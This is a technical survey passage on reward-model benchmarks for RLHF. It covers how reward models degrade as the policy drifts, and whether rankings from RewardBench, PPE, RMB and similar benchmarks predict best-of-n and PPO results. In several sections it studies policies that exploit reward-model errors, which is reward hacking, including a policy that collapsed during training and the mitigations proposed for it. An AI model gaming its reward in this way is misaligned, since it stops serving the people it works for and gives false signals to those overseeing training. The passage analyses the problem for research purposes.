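Let $\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\phi)$ be a reward model's expected loss on responses from policy $\pi$. Let $\phi_1$ be the parameters that minimize it for the starting policy and $\phi_t$ those that minimize it for the policy at step $t$. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\phi_1) \;\geq\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_t}(\phi_t)$$

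The two sides are typically equal only before the first update. After that, the reward model is generally no longer the best available for the responses it scores, even if its training data was unlimited. This holds only if no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces human preferences exactly, because such a setting would be the best for every policy.

Drift also favours responses that the reward model overrates, because of the reweighting by $e^{r/\beta}$ on which DPO is based. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this reweighting exponential tilting. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model scores one of them 0.5 too high. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the overrated response ends up $e^5$ (about 148) times as likely as the other. A benchmark counts the error once, but it would count far more if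 accuracy were weighted by the policy's probabilities.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put an upper limit on the cost. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and measure the reward model's mean squared error $L$ on its training distribution. Optimizing against the reward model instead of the true reward then misjudges a policy's value by at most

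$$C\,\sqrt{L}, \qquad C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\big[w^2\big]}$$

Here $w$ is how many times more likely a prompt and response are under the new policy than in the training data. If nothing has changed, $C$ is 1. Suppose the policy now writes only responses that used to make up 1% of its output, each 100 times as often as before. Then $C$ is 10, and if the typical error in the training data is 0.05, the average error under the new policy can be as high as 0.5. It reaches 0.5 if all of the reward model's errors were in that 1%.

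Tang and colleagues also show that $C$ is at most the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. If coding prompts go from 10% of the training data to 50% in use, while the mix within each group stays the same, the prompt factor is 1.67. Multiplying this by the policy factor of 10 raises the limit on $C$ to 16.7.

The bound describes the worst case, so the actual loss may be much smaller. It also doesn't apply directly to leaderboard scores, because it depends on the squared error of the rewards, which pairwise labels don't normally provide.

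Correcting for drift appears to help. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model at intervals on the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write. They report better policies than standard PPO and DPO on summarization and chat tasks. But the weights can become extreme. If every token in two 300-token responses becomes 1% more likely, the pair's weight rises to about 390. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) instead keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses during PPO, and reports faster training. Both papers test their own methods, but these corrections should have helped little if drift were harmless.

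A benchmark maker can't solve the problem by adding responses from a partly trained policy. Each reward model changes the policy differently during training, so responses from a policy trained with one reward model will be off-policy for the others.

### Measuring reward quality during training

The alternative is to check the reward model on the policy's responses during training, which requires labels for those responses. Casper and colleagues observe that without labels it is hard to notice when the policy has begun to exploit the reward model's errors. They suggest tracking how far the policy has drifted or how much several reward models disagree, but neither measures accuracy directly.

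In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) used a gold model to label the responses. They trained policies with a variant of GRPO, an algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each. Training makes responses that score above the average more likely and the rest less likely. The reward model therefore has to place each response on the correct side of the average.

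Their method estimates how easily a small change to the reward model's last layer would move a response to the other side, and reduces the influence of responses that move easily. In most settings, the resulting policies had the highest win rate according to the gold model. The reward model was also more accurate during training, although its parameters never changed. On-policy accuracy therefore depends partly on the training method, which a ranking of reward models alone cannot capture. The method can still miss errors when the reward model is wrong about a response but a small change would not move it to the other side.

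Math problems with known answers make direct measurement easier. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B by GRPO with two versions of a 27-billion-parameter judge. One version, made by their company, FuturixAI, had an added layer that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. The other took this probability from the underlying model's next-token predictions. They checked all 25,600 responses in each run against an answer key but did not use the results in training.

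| Measure | FuturixAI model | Next-token judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between stated probability and actual accuracy | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Found the only correct answer among eight | 59.3% | 52.3% |
| Policy's accuracy on MATH500 after training (72.2% before) | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The FuturixAI model's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the 100 steps, with no sign of reward hacking. But its advantage as a judge did not produce a clearly better policy, as the 1.3-point difference on MATH500 is within the noise. One reason is that in 57% of groups the policy got all eight answers right or all eight wrong, which left the judge little to distinguish. The experiment also had only one run per judge, a small policy and short training, so it is weak evidence about longer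 runs or tasks without answer keys.

Changing the prompts did affect the judge. When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the original policy usually failed, the FuturixAI model gave answers an average 0.28 probability of being correct, but only 17% were correct. The chance that it scored a correct answer above a wrong one fell to 89%. They had calibrated the model on answers to problems of mixed difficulty, and that calibration did not carry over to the harder problems.

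Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared it with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top scalar model on RewardBench 2, using the Brier score, the mean squared error of a predicted probability. After both were calibrated on 100 labels, Skywork had lower error on RewardBench 2 (0.153 against 0.214) but higher error on individual model answers from PPE (0.217 against 0.184). Part of the reversal may come from the format, because a scalar model's scores are comparable only within a prompt. They did not train a policy with the Skywork model, so it is unknown which test would have identified the better reward model for their policy.

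## Do rankings predict best-of-n results?

Researchers can also check directly whether reward models that rank higher on a benchmark give better results in use. Best-of-n selection is the easier use to test because the policy generates its responses only once, and every reward model scores the same stored set. The researchers then compare the responses each reward model selects. Several benchmark makers have done this and report that their rankings predict the outcome. Their evidence supports using rankings to tell bad reward models from decent ones, but it is much weaker for choosing among the leaders.

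### Correlation and regret

To validate a benchmark, researchers give each reward model $i$ in a set a benchmark score $b_i$ and a downstream score $q_i$. The downstream score might be the share of math problems a policy gets right when that reward model selects its answers. The Pearson correlation measures how close the resulting points lie to a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)(q_i-\bar q)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2\,\sum_i (q_i-\bar q)^2}}$$

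In a Pearson correlation, each model contributes the product of its deviations from the average on the two measures, so one or two very bad models can account for most of the correlation. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so a very bad model counts only as last place.

Neither number tells a developer how much they would lose by trusting the leaderboard. That loss is the regret from picking the top-ranked model:

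$$\text{regret} = \max_i q_i - q_{\text{leader}}$$

A benchmark could have a correlation near 1 because it orders a hundred mediocre models perfectly, even if it misplaces the best five. Correlation is useful for discarding bad models, but regret matters more when choosing a single model to use. However, regret is a noisy measure because it depends on one pick.

### RewardBench 2's test of 113 reward models

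Malik and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. They used Tülu 3 8B SFT, a model that had not yet had preference training, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven evaluations: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (following instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). The 113 reward models each scored all 16 responses, and the researchers graded each reward model's top-scoring response as if it were Tülu's only answer to the prompt.

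The Pearson correlation between the average RewardBench 2 score and the average downstream score was 0.87. If the 113 models were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.82 to 0.91. The real uncertainty is probably larger because many of the models are likely to be nearly identical, since the RewardBench 2 team trained 120 reward models for the project by varying a few settings.

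Of the six domains, Factuality correlated most strongly with the downstream average. Malik and colleagues find this encouraging, since spotting false statements helps with many tasks. The Math domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval+ especially well. Focus and Ties were less predictive, but the researchers point out that none of the seven evaluations directly tests those skills. These two domains make up a third of the overall score, so a developer who mainly wants correct answers may learn more from the scores on the other four. IFEval and PopQA were the hardest evaluations to predict, but they also correlated less with the others.

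Using a weaker policy helped the benchmark predict downstream results. The researchers first tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses were correct. A prompt can separate reward models only if some of its responses are right and others wrong, because otherwise every reward model gets the same score on it. With the stronger policies, the downstream evaluations stopped correlating even with one another, so no benchmark could have predicted them all. Using a weaker policy is a sensible way to get a measurable signal, but for a developer with a strong policy and easy prompts, the choice of reward model will probably matter less than this test suggests.

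RewardBench 2's check for overlapping prompts also matters here. Without it, a high correlation could arise just because both tests used the same questions. A reward model that had memorized some of those questions would do well on both tests, which would look like evidence that the benchmark predicts best-of-n results.

### Why best-of-n is the favourable case

Best-of-n selection is nearly the same task as RewardBench 2. In every domain of the benchmark except Ties, a reward model has to score the best of four prepared responses highest, and in best-of-16 it has to do the same with sixteen responses. Both tasks depend only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can get the size of the gaps between scores wrong without doing worse at either.

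Best-of-n also leaves the policy unchanged, so the policy cannot learn to write more of what the reward model overrates. Selection can make overrated responses more common, but best-of-16 makes no response more than 16 times as likely, while training has no such fixed limit. Even when Wen and colleagues selected from 1,280 responses, accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results. If a benchmark failed to predict best-of-n results, there would be little reason to expect it to predict anything harder.

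### What 0.87 means for the leading models

A correlation describes a particular set of models, and it shrinks when the set becomes more alike. Suppose the relation between benchmark and downstream scores is linear, with the same amount of scatter around the line everywhere. Over the full set, benchmark scores explain a share $r^2$ of the variance in downstream scores and leave $1-r^2$ unexplained. Now keep only models whose benchmark scores have $k$ times the original standard deviation. The explained variance shrinks by a factor of $k^2$, the unexplained variance stays the same, and the new correlation is

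$$r' = \frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

| Spread of benchmark scores, compared with the full set | Correlation |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.87 |
| half | 0.66 |
| a quarter | 0.40 |
| a tenth | 0.17 |

The 21 leading models on RewardBench 2 have scores with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the standard deviation across all 113 models were about 12 points, or about four times as large, benchmark scores would explain only 16% of the variance in best-of-n results among the leaders, compared with 76% across the full set.

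On the same assumptions, a one-point lead predicts the same downstream gain near the top of the benchmark as anywhere else. The correlation is lower among the leaders because their scores are closer together while the scatter is as large as ever. The formula's estimate of 0.40 would be too low if leading models scatter less than poor ones, and too high if downstream results level off as benchmark scores rise.

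Benchmark makers often deliberately test models with a wide range of scores. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes a test with the same design, in which 20 reward models, selected for their varied benchmark scores, each choose from 16 responses. This is a good way to find out whether a benchmark measures anything relevant, but it also yields a higher correlation than a developer comparing five good models would see.

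### Seventeen reward models and five benchmarks

Readers can check the formula against the individual results that Malik and colleagues published for their own 17 reward models, including the three trained on reversed preferences. Over all 17, the Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 results is 0.91. Removing those three reduces the standard deviation of the benchmark scores to 36% of what it was. The formula then predicts a correlation of 0.63 for the other 14, and the actual value is 0.65. The Spearman correlation falls less, from 0.79 to 0.67, because ranks limit the influence of extreme models.

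The researchers also ran the 17 models on other benchmarks, including the two halves of PPE by Frick and colleagues. The table shows each benchmark's Pearson correlation with the same best-of-16 results, calculated from the published scores, and the regret from picking the benchmark's top model.

| Benchmark | Correlation, all 17 models | Correlation without the three bad ones | Regret in points |
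|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.7 |
| PPE, answer keys | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.7 or 2.8 (two models tie for first) |

All five benchmarks look excellent and almost interchangeable when the bad models are included, but the original RewardBench does much worse than the others once those models are removed. Correlation and regret also rank the benchmarks differently. The human votes in PPE have the highest correlation but the largest regret, while RewardBench 2 has a moderate correlation but ranks the best model first. Choosing at random among the 14 remaining models would give an average regret of 4.0 points, so every benchmark in the table is better than guessing.

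Fourteen models are too few to rank the benchmarks. The 95% interval for RewardBench 2's correlation of 0.65 runs from about 0.2 to 0.9, which includes the correlations for all the others. Some benchmarks may also correlate better because they share prompts with the seven evaluations behind the best-of-16 scores. The half of PPE that uses answer keys, for example, takes questions from two of them, MATH and IFEval. But shared prompts can't fully explain the differences, because the original RewardBench also draws on two of the evaluations, AlpacaEval and HumanEval, and still has the lowest correlation.

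Two reward models trained only on Skywork's preference data substantially lower RewardBench's figure. They score 88.3 and 87.1 on RewardBench but only 50.0 and 49.2 in best-of-16. A reward model with the same base model, trained only on Tülu's preference data, scores 78.8 on RewardBench and 53.6 in best-of-16. Skywork's data may raise the benchmark score more than the underlying ability. The Tülu-trained model could also have an advantage in best-of-16 because its training data includes responses from Tülu 3 8B SFT, the policy that generated the 16 candidates.

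RewardBench 2's success in predicting the top best-of-16 results also depends on the three models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which take the first three places in both rankings, in the same order. Among the ten Tülu-based models that score above 55 on RewardBench 2, the correlation between benchmark and best-of-16 results is −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. The benchmark identified the better base model but gave no visible help in choosing among these ten.

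A straight line fitted to the 14 models gives a rough idea of what a lead is worth. Each point on RewardBench 2 goes with 0.24 points in best-of-16, and individual models typically miss the line by 1.9 points. If those misses are independent and normally distributed, the higher-ranked of two models gives the better best-of-16 result with these probabilities:

| Lead on RewardBench 2 | Chance that the higher-ranked model selects better |
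|---|---|
| 2 points | 57% |
| 5 points | 67% |
| 10 points | 81% |
| 20 points | 96% |

First place leads second by two points on the published RewardBench 2 table. The estimate comes from closely related models and one policy, so the percentages could be quite different for other models or policies.

### RMB's best-of-five test

Zhou and colleagues added a second test to RMB to bring the benchmark closer to how reward models are used. In addition to pairs, the benchmark has 3,786 lists, each with a prompt, one winning response and at least two losing ones. Scores on the lists average 17.5% lower than scores on the pairs and are more spread out.

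RMB tested its two formats, pairs and lists, by having reward models pick the best of five responses to prompts from three outside tests. MixEval-Hard and Arena-Hard measured helpfulness, and AdvBench measured safety. The five responses came either from one policy or from five different small models. Measured by Spearman correlation, RMB's rankings correlated positively with the results, with lists generally correlating better than pairs, while RewardBench's rankings correlated poorly.

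This supports the idea that a benchmark should resemble the task it represents, and it fits the evidence from RewardMATH, where harder formats and more varied responses improved prediction. But the evidence is limited, because Zhou and colleagues tested only scalar reward models, and RMB's leaderboard has just eight. With eight models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. They also left out generative judges, including the top-ranked GPT-4o, because running them would have required too much AI feedback, which they feared could let bias build up.

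Later papers sometimes overstate the result. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites RMB as showing that pairwise accuracy correlates "only weakly" with downstream quality. In the RMB paper, Zhou and colleagues call RewardBench's correlation poor, but they report positive correlations for their own benchmark and say only that its best-of-n lists generally correlate better than its pairs.

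Using models as judges also makes the correlation harder to interpret. GPT-4 Turbo supplied RMB's labels, and Arena-Hard normally uses a version of GPT-4 Turbo to compare answers. If GPT-4 Turbo is biased toward long answers, a reward model with the same bias will score well on RMB and also select responses that win on Arena-Hard. The correlation would then show that the reward model agrees with GPT-4, but not necessarily that it selects better responses. RewardBench 2's test is less exposed to this problem because most of its seven evaluations have answers that a program can check.

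RMB also shows why a developer shouldn't rely on the overall rank, since a single average of helpfulness and harmlessness can't predict both outcomes well. Among RMB's top ten models, the rankings for the two abilities have a correlation of −0.57. Eurus-RM-7B, for example, leads the scalar models on helpfulness but is average on harmlessness.

### Personalized RewardBench and its six models

*Personalized RewardBench* (April 2026) makes one of the more ambitious claims to predict downstream results. Each of its 2,830 pairs consists of two good answers to a question from a particular user. The chosen answer covers the points the user wanted, and the rejected one avoids them.

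For the validation, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, wrote 16 responses per question, and six scalar reward models each picked one. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct then scored each pick on how well it covered the user's points. The researchers also trained the same policy with PPO against each reward model. Before selection or PPO training, the policy's average score was 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
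|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The new benchmark's scores have a Spearman correlation with downstream quality of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations are lower for two older sets of personalized preferences, drawn from Chatbot Arena and the PRISM dataset. Both have a correlation of 0.09 for best-of-n, and for PPO they have 0.03 and 0.14, respectively. The researchers describe the new benchmark's correlation with downstream quality as strong.

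The data don't support that description. With six models, a Spearman correlation needs to be about 0.89 to be significant, and these are far below that. The result also depends heavily on one model. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward came last on the benchmark by 11 points but second in best-of-n. Without it, the correlation for best-of-n would be 0.70. The researchers defend their rankings by noting that each accuracy is based on hundreds of pairs. That makes each model's score more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from only six models.

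The benchmark did rank the right model first, which explains its most impressive figure, an NDCG of 0.92 for best-of-n. The older sets score 0.66 and 0.70. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of a ranking. With six models and the paper's formula, any order with the right model first scores at least 0.90, and a random order averages 0.70. So the 0.92 mostly reflects one correct pick, which would happen by chance one time in six.

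The comparison with the older sets is also uneven, because the best-of-n test uses the new benchmark's own questions and the same lists of points that answers should include, while the older sets contain other people's questions. A developer whose users ask different questions would face the same mismatch, so the new benchmark's rankings may predict that developer's best-of-n results less well.

The judge may have affected the result too. It agreed with human ratings on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but the two answers in each pair differ sharply by design. The judge gave the chosen answers an average of 0.86 and the rejected ones 0.39. If the scales match, the best-of-16 picks, at 0.18 to 0.23, covered the users' points less well than the benchmark's rejected answers. Nobody checked the judge on responses so weak and similar. It also gives credit for each point an answer covers, which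 could favour reward models that pick longer responses. The benchmark's answers were limited to 100 words, so preferring longer ones would help little there. This might explain how the model ranked last on the benchmark came second in best-of-16, but the researchers did not test it.

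## Do rankings predict the result of training?

Unlike best-of-n selection, training changes the policy, so testing whether a ranking predicts the result requires a separate training run for each reward model. The studies are therefore small, and the largest compares only 17 reward models.

### Human votes on nine trained policies

Frick and colleagues built PPE to predict the outcome of training, and they tested it on real users. They chose nine popular reward models with high RewardBench scores and used each to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Every run used the same 8,000 prompts, with 7,000 from Chatbot Arena conversations and 500 each from MMLU-Pro and MATH. Before this training, the Llama model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and each reward model scored them. The highest-scoring response became the chosen response, and one picked at random from the ranking became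 the rejected response. They then used DPO to train each copy on the resulting pairs.

For six days in September 2024, Chatbot Arena users compared the nine policies with one another and with three unmodified Llama models, without knowing which was which. They cast 12,190 votes, which the researchers converted into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model. The most improved policy was rated 38 points above the starting model, which means it would be expected to win about 55% of votes against that model.

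| Reward model used in training | Policy's Arena rating (95% interval) | Accuracy on PPE human votes | Accuracy on PPE answer keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 61% |
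| none (starting model) | 1178 (1168–1187) | | |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 61% |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement that voters could detect. One of them was Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, which ranked first on RewardBench at the time. Across the nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues report that accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the ratings best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77.

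With nine reward models, the 95% interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also looked at 49 combinations of metric and prompt category in the human votes alone. The highest of many noisy correlations tends to be too high, as does the top score on a leaderboard. The overall accuracies in the table correlate with the ratings at 0.71 for human votes and 0.66 for answer keys, but without the two Athene models, these figures fall to 0.28 and 0.38. Frick is also the first author of the Athene release, but blind voting protects the ratings themselves from favouritism. RewardBench's negative correlation is no more reliable, because all nine models came from the upper end of that leaderboard.

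PPE's human votes can also be used to measure how well a reward model ranks whole chatbots, but this ability had almost no correlation with the quality of the policy trained on that reward model. Skywork's 27B model ranked PPE's 20 chatbots in nearly the same order as the voters did (a Spearman correlation of 0.95, the highest of the nine reward models), yet it had the lowest accuracy on individual votes. A reward model's mistakes can average out over thousands of answers when it ranks chatbots, whereas in training the policy learns from each mistake.

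A reward model's score in its weakest prompt category predicted the ratings slightly better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80 compared with 0.77. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak. That would be a good reason to look at the lowest category score on a leaderboard, but nine models are too few to distinguish between the two correlations.

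This experiment also leaves out the hardest part of RLHF, which is scoring new responses as the policy changes during training. It uses DPO on reward-selected pairs, and the reward model scores each response once, before training begins. All the responses come from the starting policy. The procedure is closer to best-of-16 selection, with the winners then used as training data, than to online reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about which reward models would remain reliable under PPO.

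### Better reward models, similar policies

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), including several of RewardBench's makers, trained four reward models with 13 or 70 billion parameters. They used either the UltraFeedback preference data alone or a larger mixture that added five other datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same policy, Tülu 2 13B, with PPO. Before PPO, the policy averaged 56.8 on 11 benchmarks and scored 46.0% on the math test GSM8K.

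| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average of 11 benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

PPO improved the policy by five to six points whichever reward model it used. The reward models' RewardBench scores span almost 19 points, but the trained policies' averages span only 1.2, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Four runs are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show that a reward model can score almost 19 points higher on RewardBench without producing a better policy.

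The choice of reward model mattered more for mathematics. The 70B UltraFeedback model raised GSM8K accuracy by five points more than the 13B version did, which explains most of its lead in the average. When Ivison and colleagues took the PPO prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B models produced large gains, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. A stronger reward model may therefore help only when the training prompts require a skill that it has and a weaker one lacks.

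Prompts could also matter far more than the reward model. In another test with a Llama 3 8B policy, replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the average score from 64.9 to 65.8. Keeping the 70B model but adding more math and coding prompts lowered the average to 58.9, below the starting level of 61.3. The low score may have come from an unlucky run, since the same change lowered the Tülu policy's score by only 0.4 points.

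The main comparison may understate how much a good reward model can help. Ivison and colleagues found that the 70B UltraFeedback model still worked well with a drift penalty that was too weak for the 13B version. Developers who adjust the penalty for each reward model could therefore see a larger difference between reward models than those who use the same penalty for all.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a project on training reasoning models, reports similarly mixed results. Training with a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one made the policy about 3% more accurate on the AIME25 math competition but changed its coding results by less than 1%. Training with the smaller model mostly made the policy's answers longer. Higher RewardBench scores generally indicated better reward models but did not always lead to better results on Arena-Hard, and a reward model's susceptibility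 to reward hacking mattered more.

### RewardBench 2's 17 training runs

Malik and colleagues ran PPO with the same 17 reward models whose best-of-16 results appear in the previous section. The policy was again Tülu 3 8B SFT, and the prompts came from the Tülu 3 preference data. They tried several settings and reported the best checkpoint (a saved stage of training), measured by its average score on nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1. Tülu 3 8B DPO, trained from the same starting policy on the same preference data, scored 60.3.

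The table gives the average scores for four groups of reward models, calculated from the appendix.

| Reward models | Number | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | PPE, human votes | PPE, answer keys | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, data including Tülu's | 9 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 60.6 | 67.3 | 62.1 | 60.1 | 79.9 |
| Tülu base, reversed preferences | 3 | 49.5 | 36.8 | 23.2 | 46.7 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.0 |
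| Tülu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 57.8 | 49.6 | 66.5 | 66.7 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 87.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 71.4 | 70.6 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 88.9 |

In the first group, RewardBench 2 scores range from 49.8 to 68.5, but every policy finished between 59.5 and 60.7. The benchmark identified very bad reward models but did not separate the decent ones from the good ones.

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct have the highest average on every benchmark in the table, but the policies trained with them scored only 54.5 to 56.4. One of the reward models trained on reversed preferences also produced a policy that scored 56.4. The two models trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also fell short, by a smaller margin. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy and be trained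 on similar prompts. The gap remained when they repeated the Llama runs with a weaker drift penalty.

The next table shows the regret that could result from picking the top-ranked of these 17 models. As in the previous section, regret is how far a result falls below the best available one, which here is 60.7.

| Ranking used to pick a reward model | Correlation with PPO results, all 17 | Correlation without the three reversed ones | Regret in points |
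|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.81 | −0.81 | 4.3 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.72 | −0.72 | 6.2 |
| RM-Bench | 0.85 | −0.72 | 4.9 |
| PPE, answer keys | 0.78 | −0.72 | 6.2 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.89 | −0.29 | 1.2 or 4.3 (two models tie for first) |
| Best-of-16 results | 0.85 | −0.54 | 6.2 |

A random choice among the 14 models without reversed preferences would have an average regret of only 1.9 points. The top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 was the best for best-of-16 but the worst of the 14 for PPO. Running best-of-16 on the developer's own policy would have led to the same mistake.

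The correlations are negative because the mismatched reward models have high benchmark scores and poor PPO results, not because accuracy is harmful. Among the nine matched models, all six correlations lie between −0.44 and 0.12, too close to zero to distinguish from chance with so few models.

### How strong the lineage effect is

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B SFT both start from Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in their later training. Other results suggest that such a small difference doesn't always lower performance by four or five points. In the PPE experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward improved a Llama policy by 26 rating points despite coming from another model family, while the Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B brought no gain. DPO may be less sensitive than PPO to whether the reward model and policy share a lineage, because in DPO the reward model never scores the policy's later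 responses.

Malik and colleagues also tested only one policy, so their results could also mean that reward models built on Llama Instruct work badly in PPO with any policy. A run with Llama Instruct as the policy would help to settle this. If lineage matters, the Llama-based reward models should do better in that run than the Tülu-based ones. The researchers could not easily test reward models less closely related to the policy, because a reward model that splits text into different tokens than the policy does is complicated to use in PPO.

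One recommendation is to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. A developer would apply the leader's training data and settings to a model from the same lineage as the policy. This avoids a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, but it works only when the recipe, including the data, is public.

The 17 runs support the warning better than the advice. Among matched reward models, those trained on both Skywork's and Tülu's data scored 64.9 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, while those trained on Tülu's data alone scored 49.8 to 60.0. The resulting policies averaged 60.0 and 60.1 respectively, so copying the higher-scoring recipe gained nothing.

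### Why the matched policies all finished near 60

One possible reason is that the policy had little room to improve. DPO brought the same starting model to 60.3 without a separate reward model. When two different methods stop at the same level, the limit may come from the policy or the preference data they share. If so, a decent reward model would be enough to reach that limit, and a better one would not improve the result.

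The choice of tasks can also hide differences between reward models. When Ivison and colleagues compared 14 preference datasets, the policies' scores varied by one point for factual knowledge and by more than nine for following instructions. Averaging over tasks that preference training barely affects makes reward models look interchangeable, because a five-point gain on one of nine tasks raises the average by less than 0.6 points.

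Reporting only the best checkpoint also hides a difference between reward models. Suppose one policy scores 57, 59, 60 and 60 at four checkpoints, and another scores 58, 60, 55 and 48. Both are reported as 60, although the second reward model makes its policy much worse if training continues. A developer can avoid this by testing every checkpoint on the tasks that matter, but testing is hardest for the open-ended requests that make a reward model necessary. Best-checkpoint reporting can't explain all the flatness, since the mismatched reward models produced poor policies even at their best checkpoints. The results therefore show what each reward model can achieve with careful monitoring, but not how safely it can be used without it.

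The nine matched reward models were also similar to one another, with closely related base models and largely the same training data. But they differed in ability, since their best-of-16 results span 5.8 points. Their PPO results span only 1.2 points, so the models' similarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### Two judges with the same accuracy

Tracking results throughout training can show what the best checkpoint's score leaves out. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracked training with two generative judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose benchmark scores were almost identical. RRM-32B led by 0.6 points on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, and by the same margin on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, but trailed by 0.1 on PPE's human votes.

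Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B each served as the judge in PPO training of a Qwen3-8B policy. For every prompt, the judge compared the policy's response with a prepared one from another model, and the policy received a reward of +1 for winning and −1 otherwise. Responses much longer than the prepared one automatically got −1. The reward rose steadily under both judges, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside benchmarks, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The length rule makes it unlikely that longer answers alone explain this.

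Lai and colleagues looked for the cause in the judges' written reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the kinder of two replies, but only because it has a bulleted list. The researchers call this spurious correctness. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write lists instead of kinder replies. To measure spurious correctness, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark label, using human comments where they existed, and then check whether the judge's reasons matched. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had reasons that did not match, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

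Their fidelity score counts a verdict only if both the label and the reasons are right:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{label accuracy} \times (1 - \text{share of correct verdicts with mismatched reasons})$$

For RRM-32B, this is 74.7% × 0.41, or 30.6%. The researchers also trained four judges of their own. Two received a reward for every correct label. The other two received a reward for a correct label only when another model, GPT-OSS-120B, confirmed that the reasons also matched. The policy averaged 53.9 on eight benchmarks before training.

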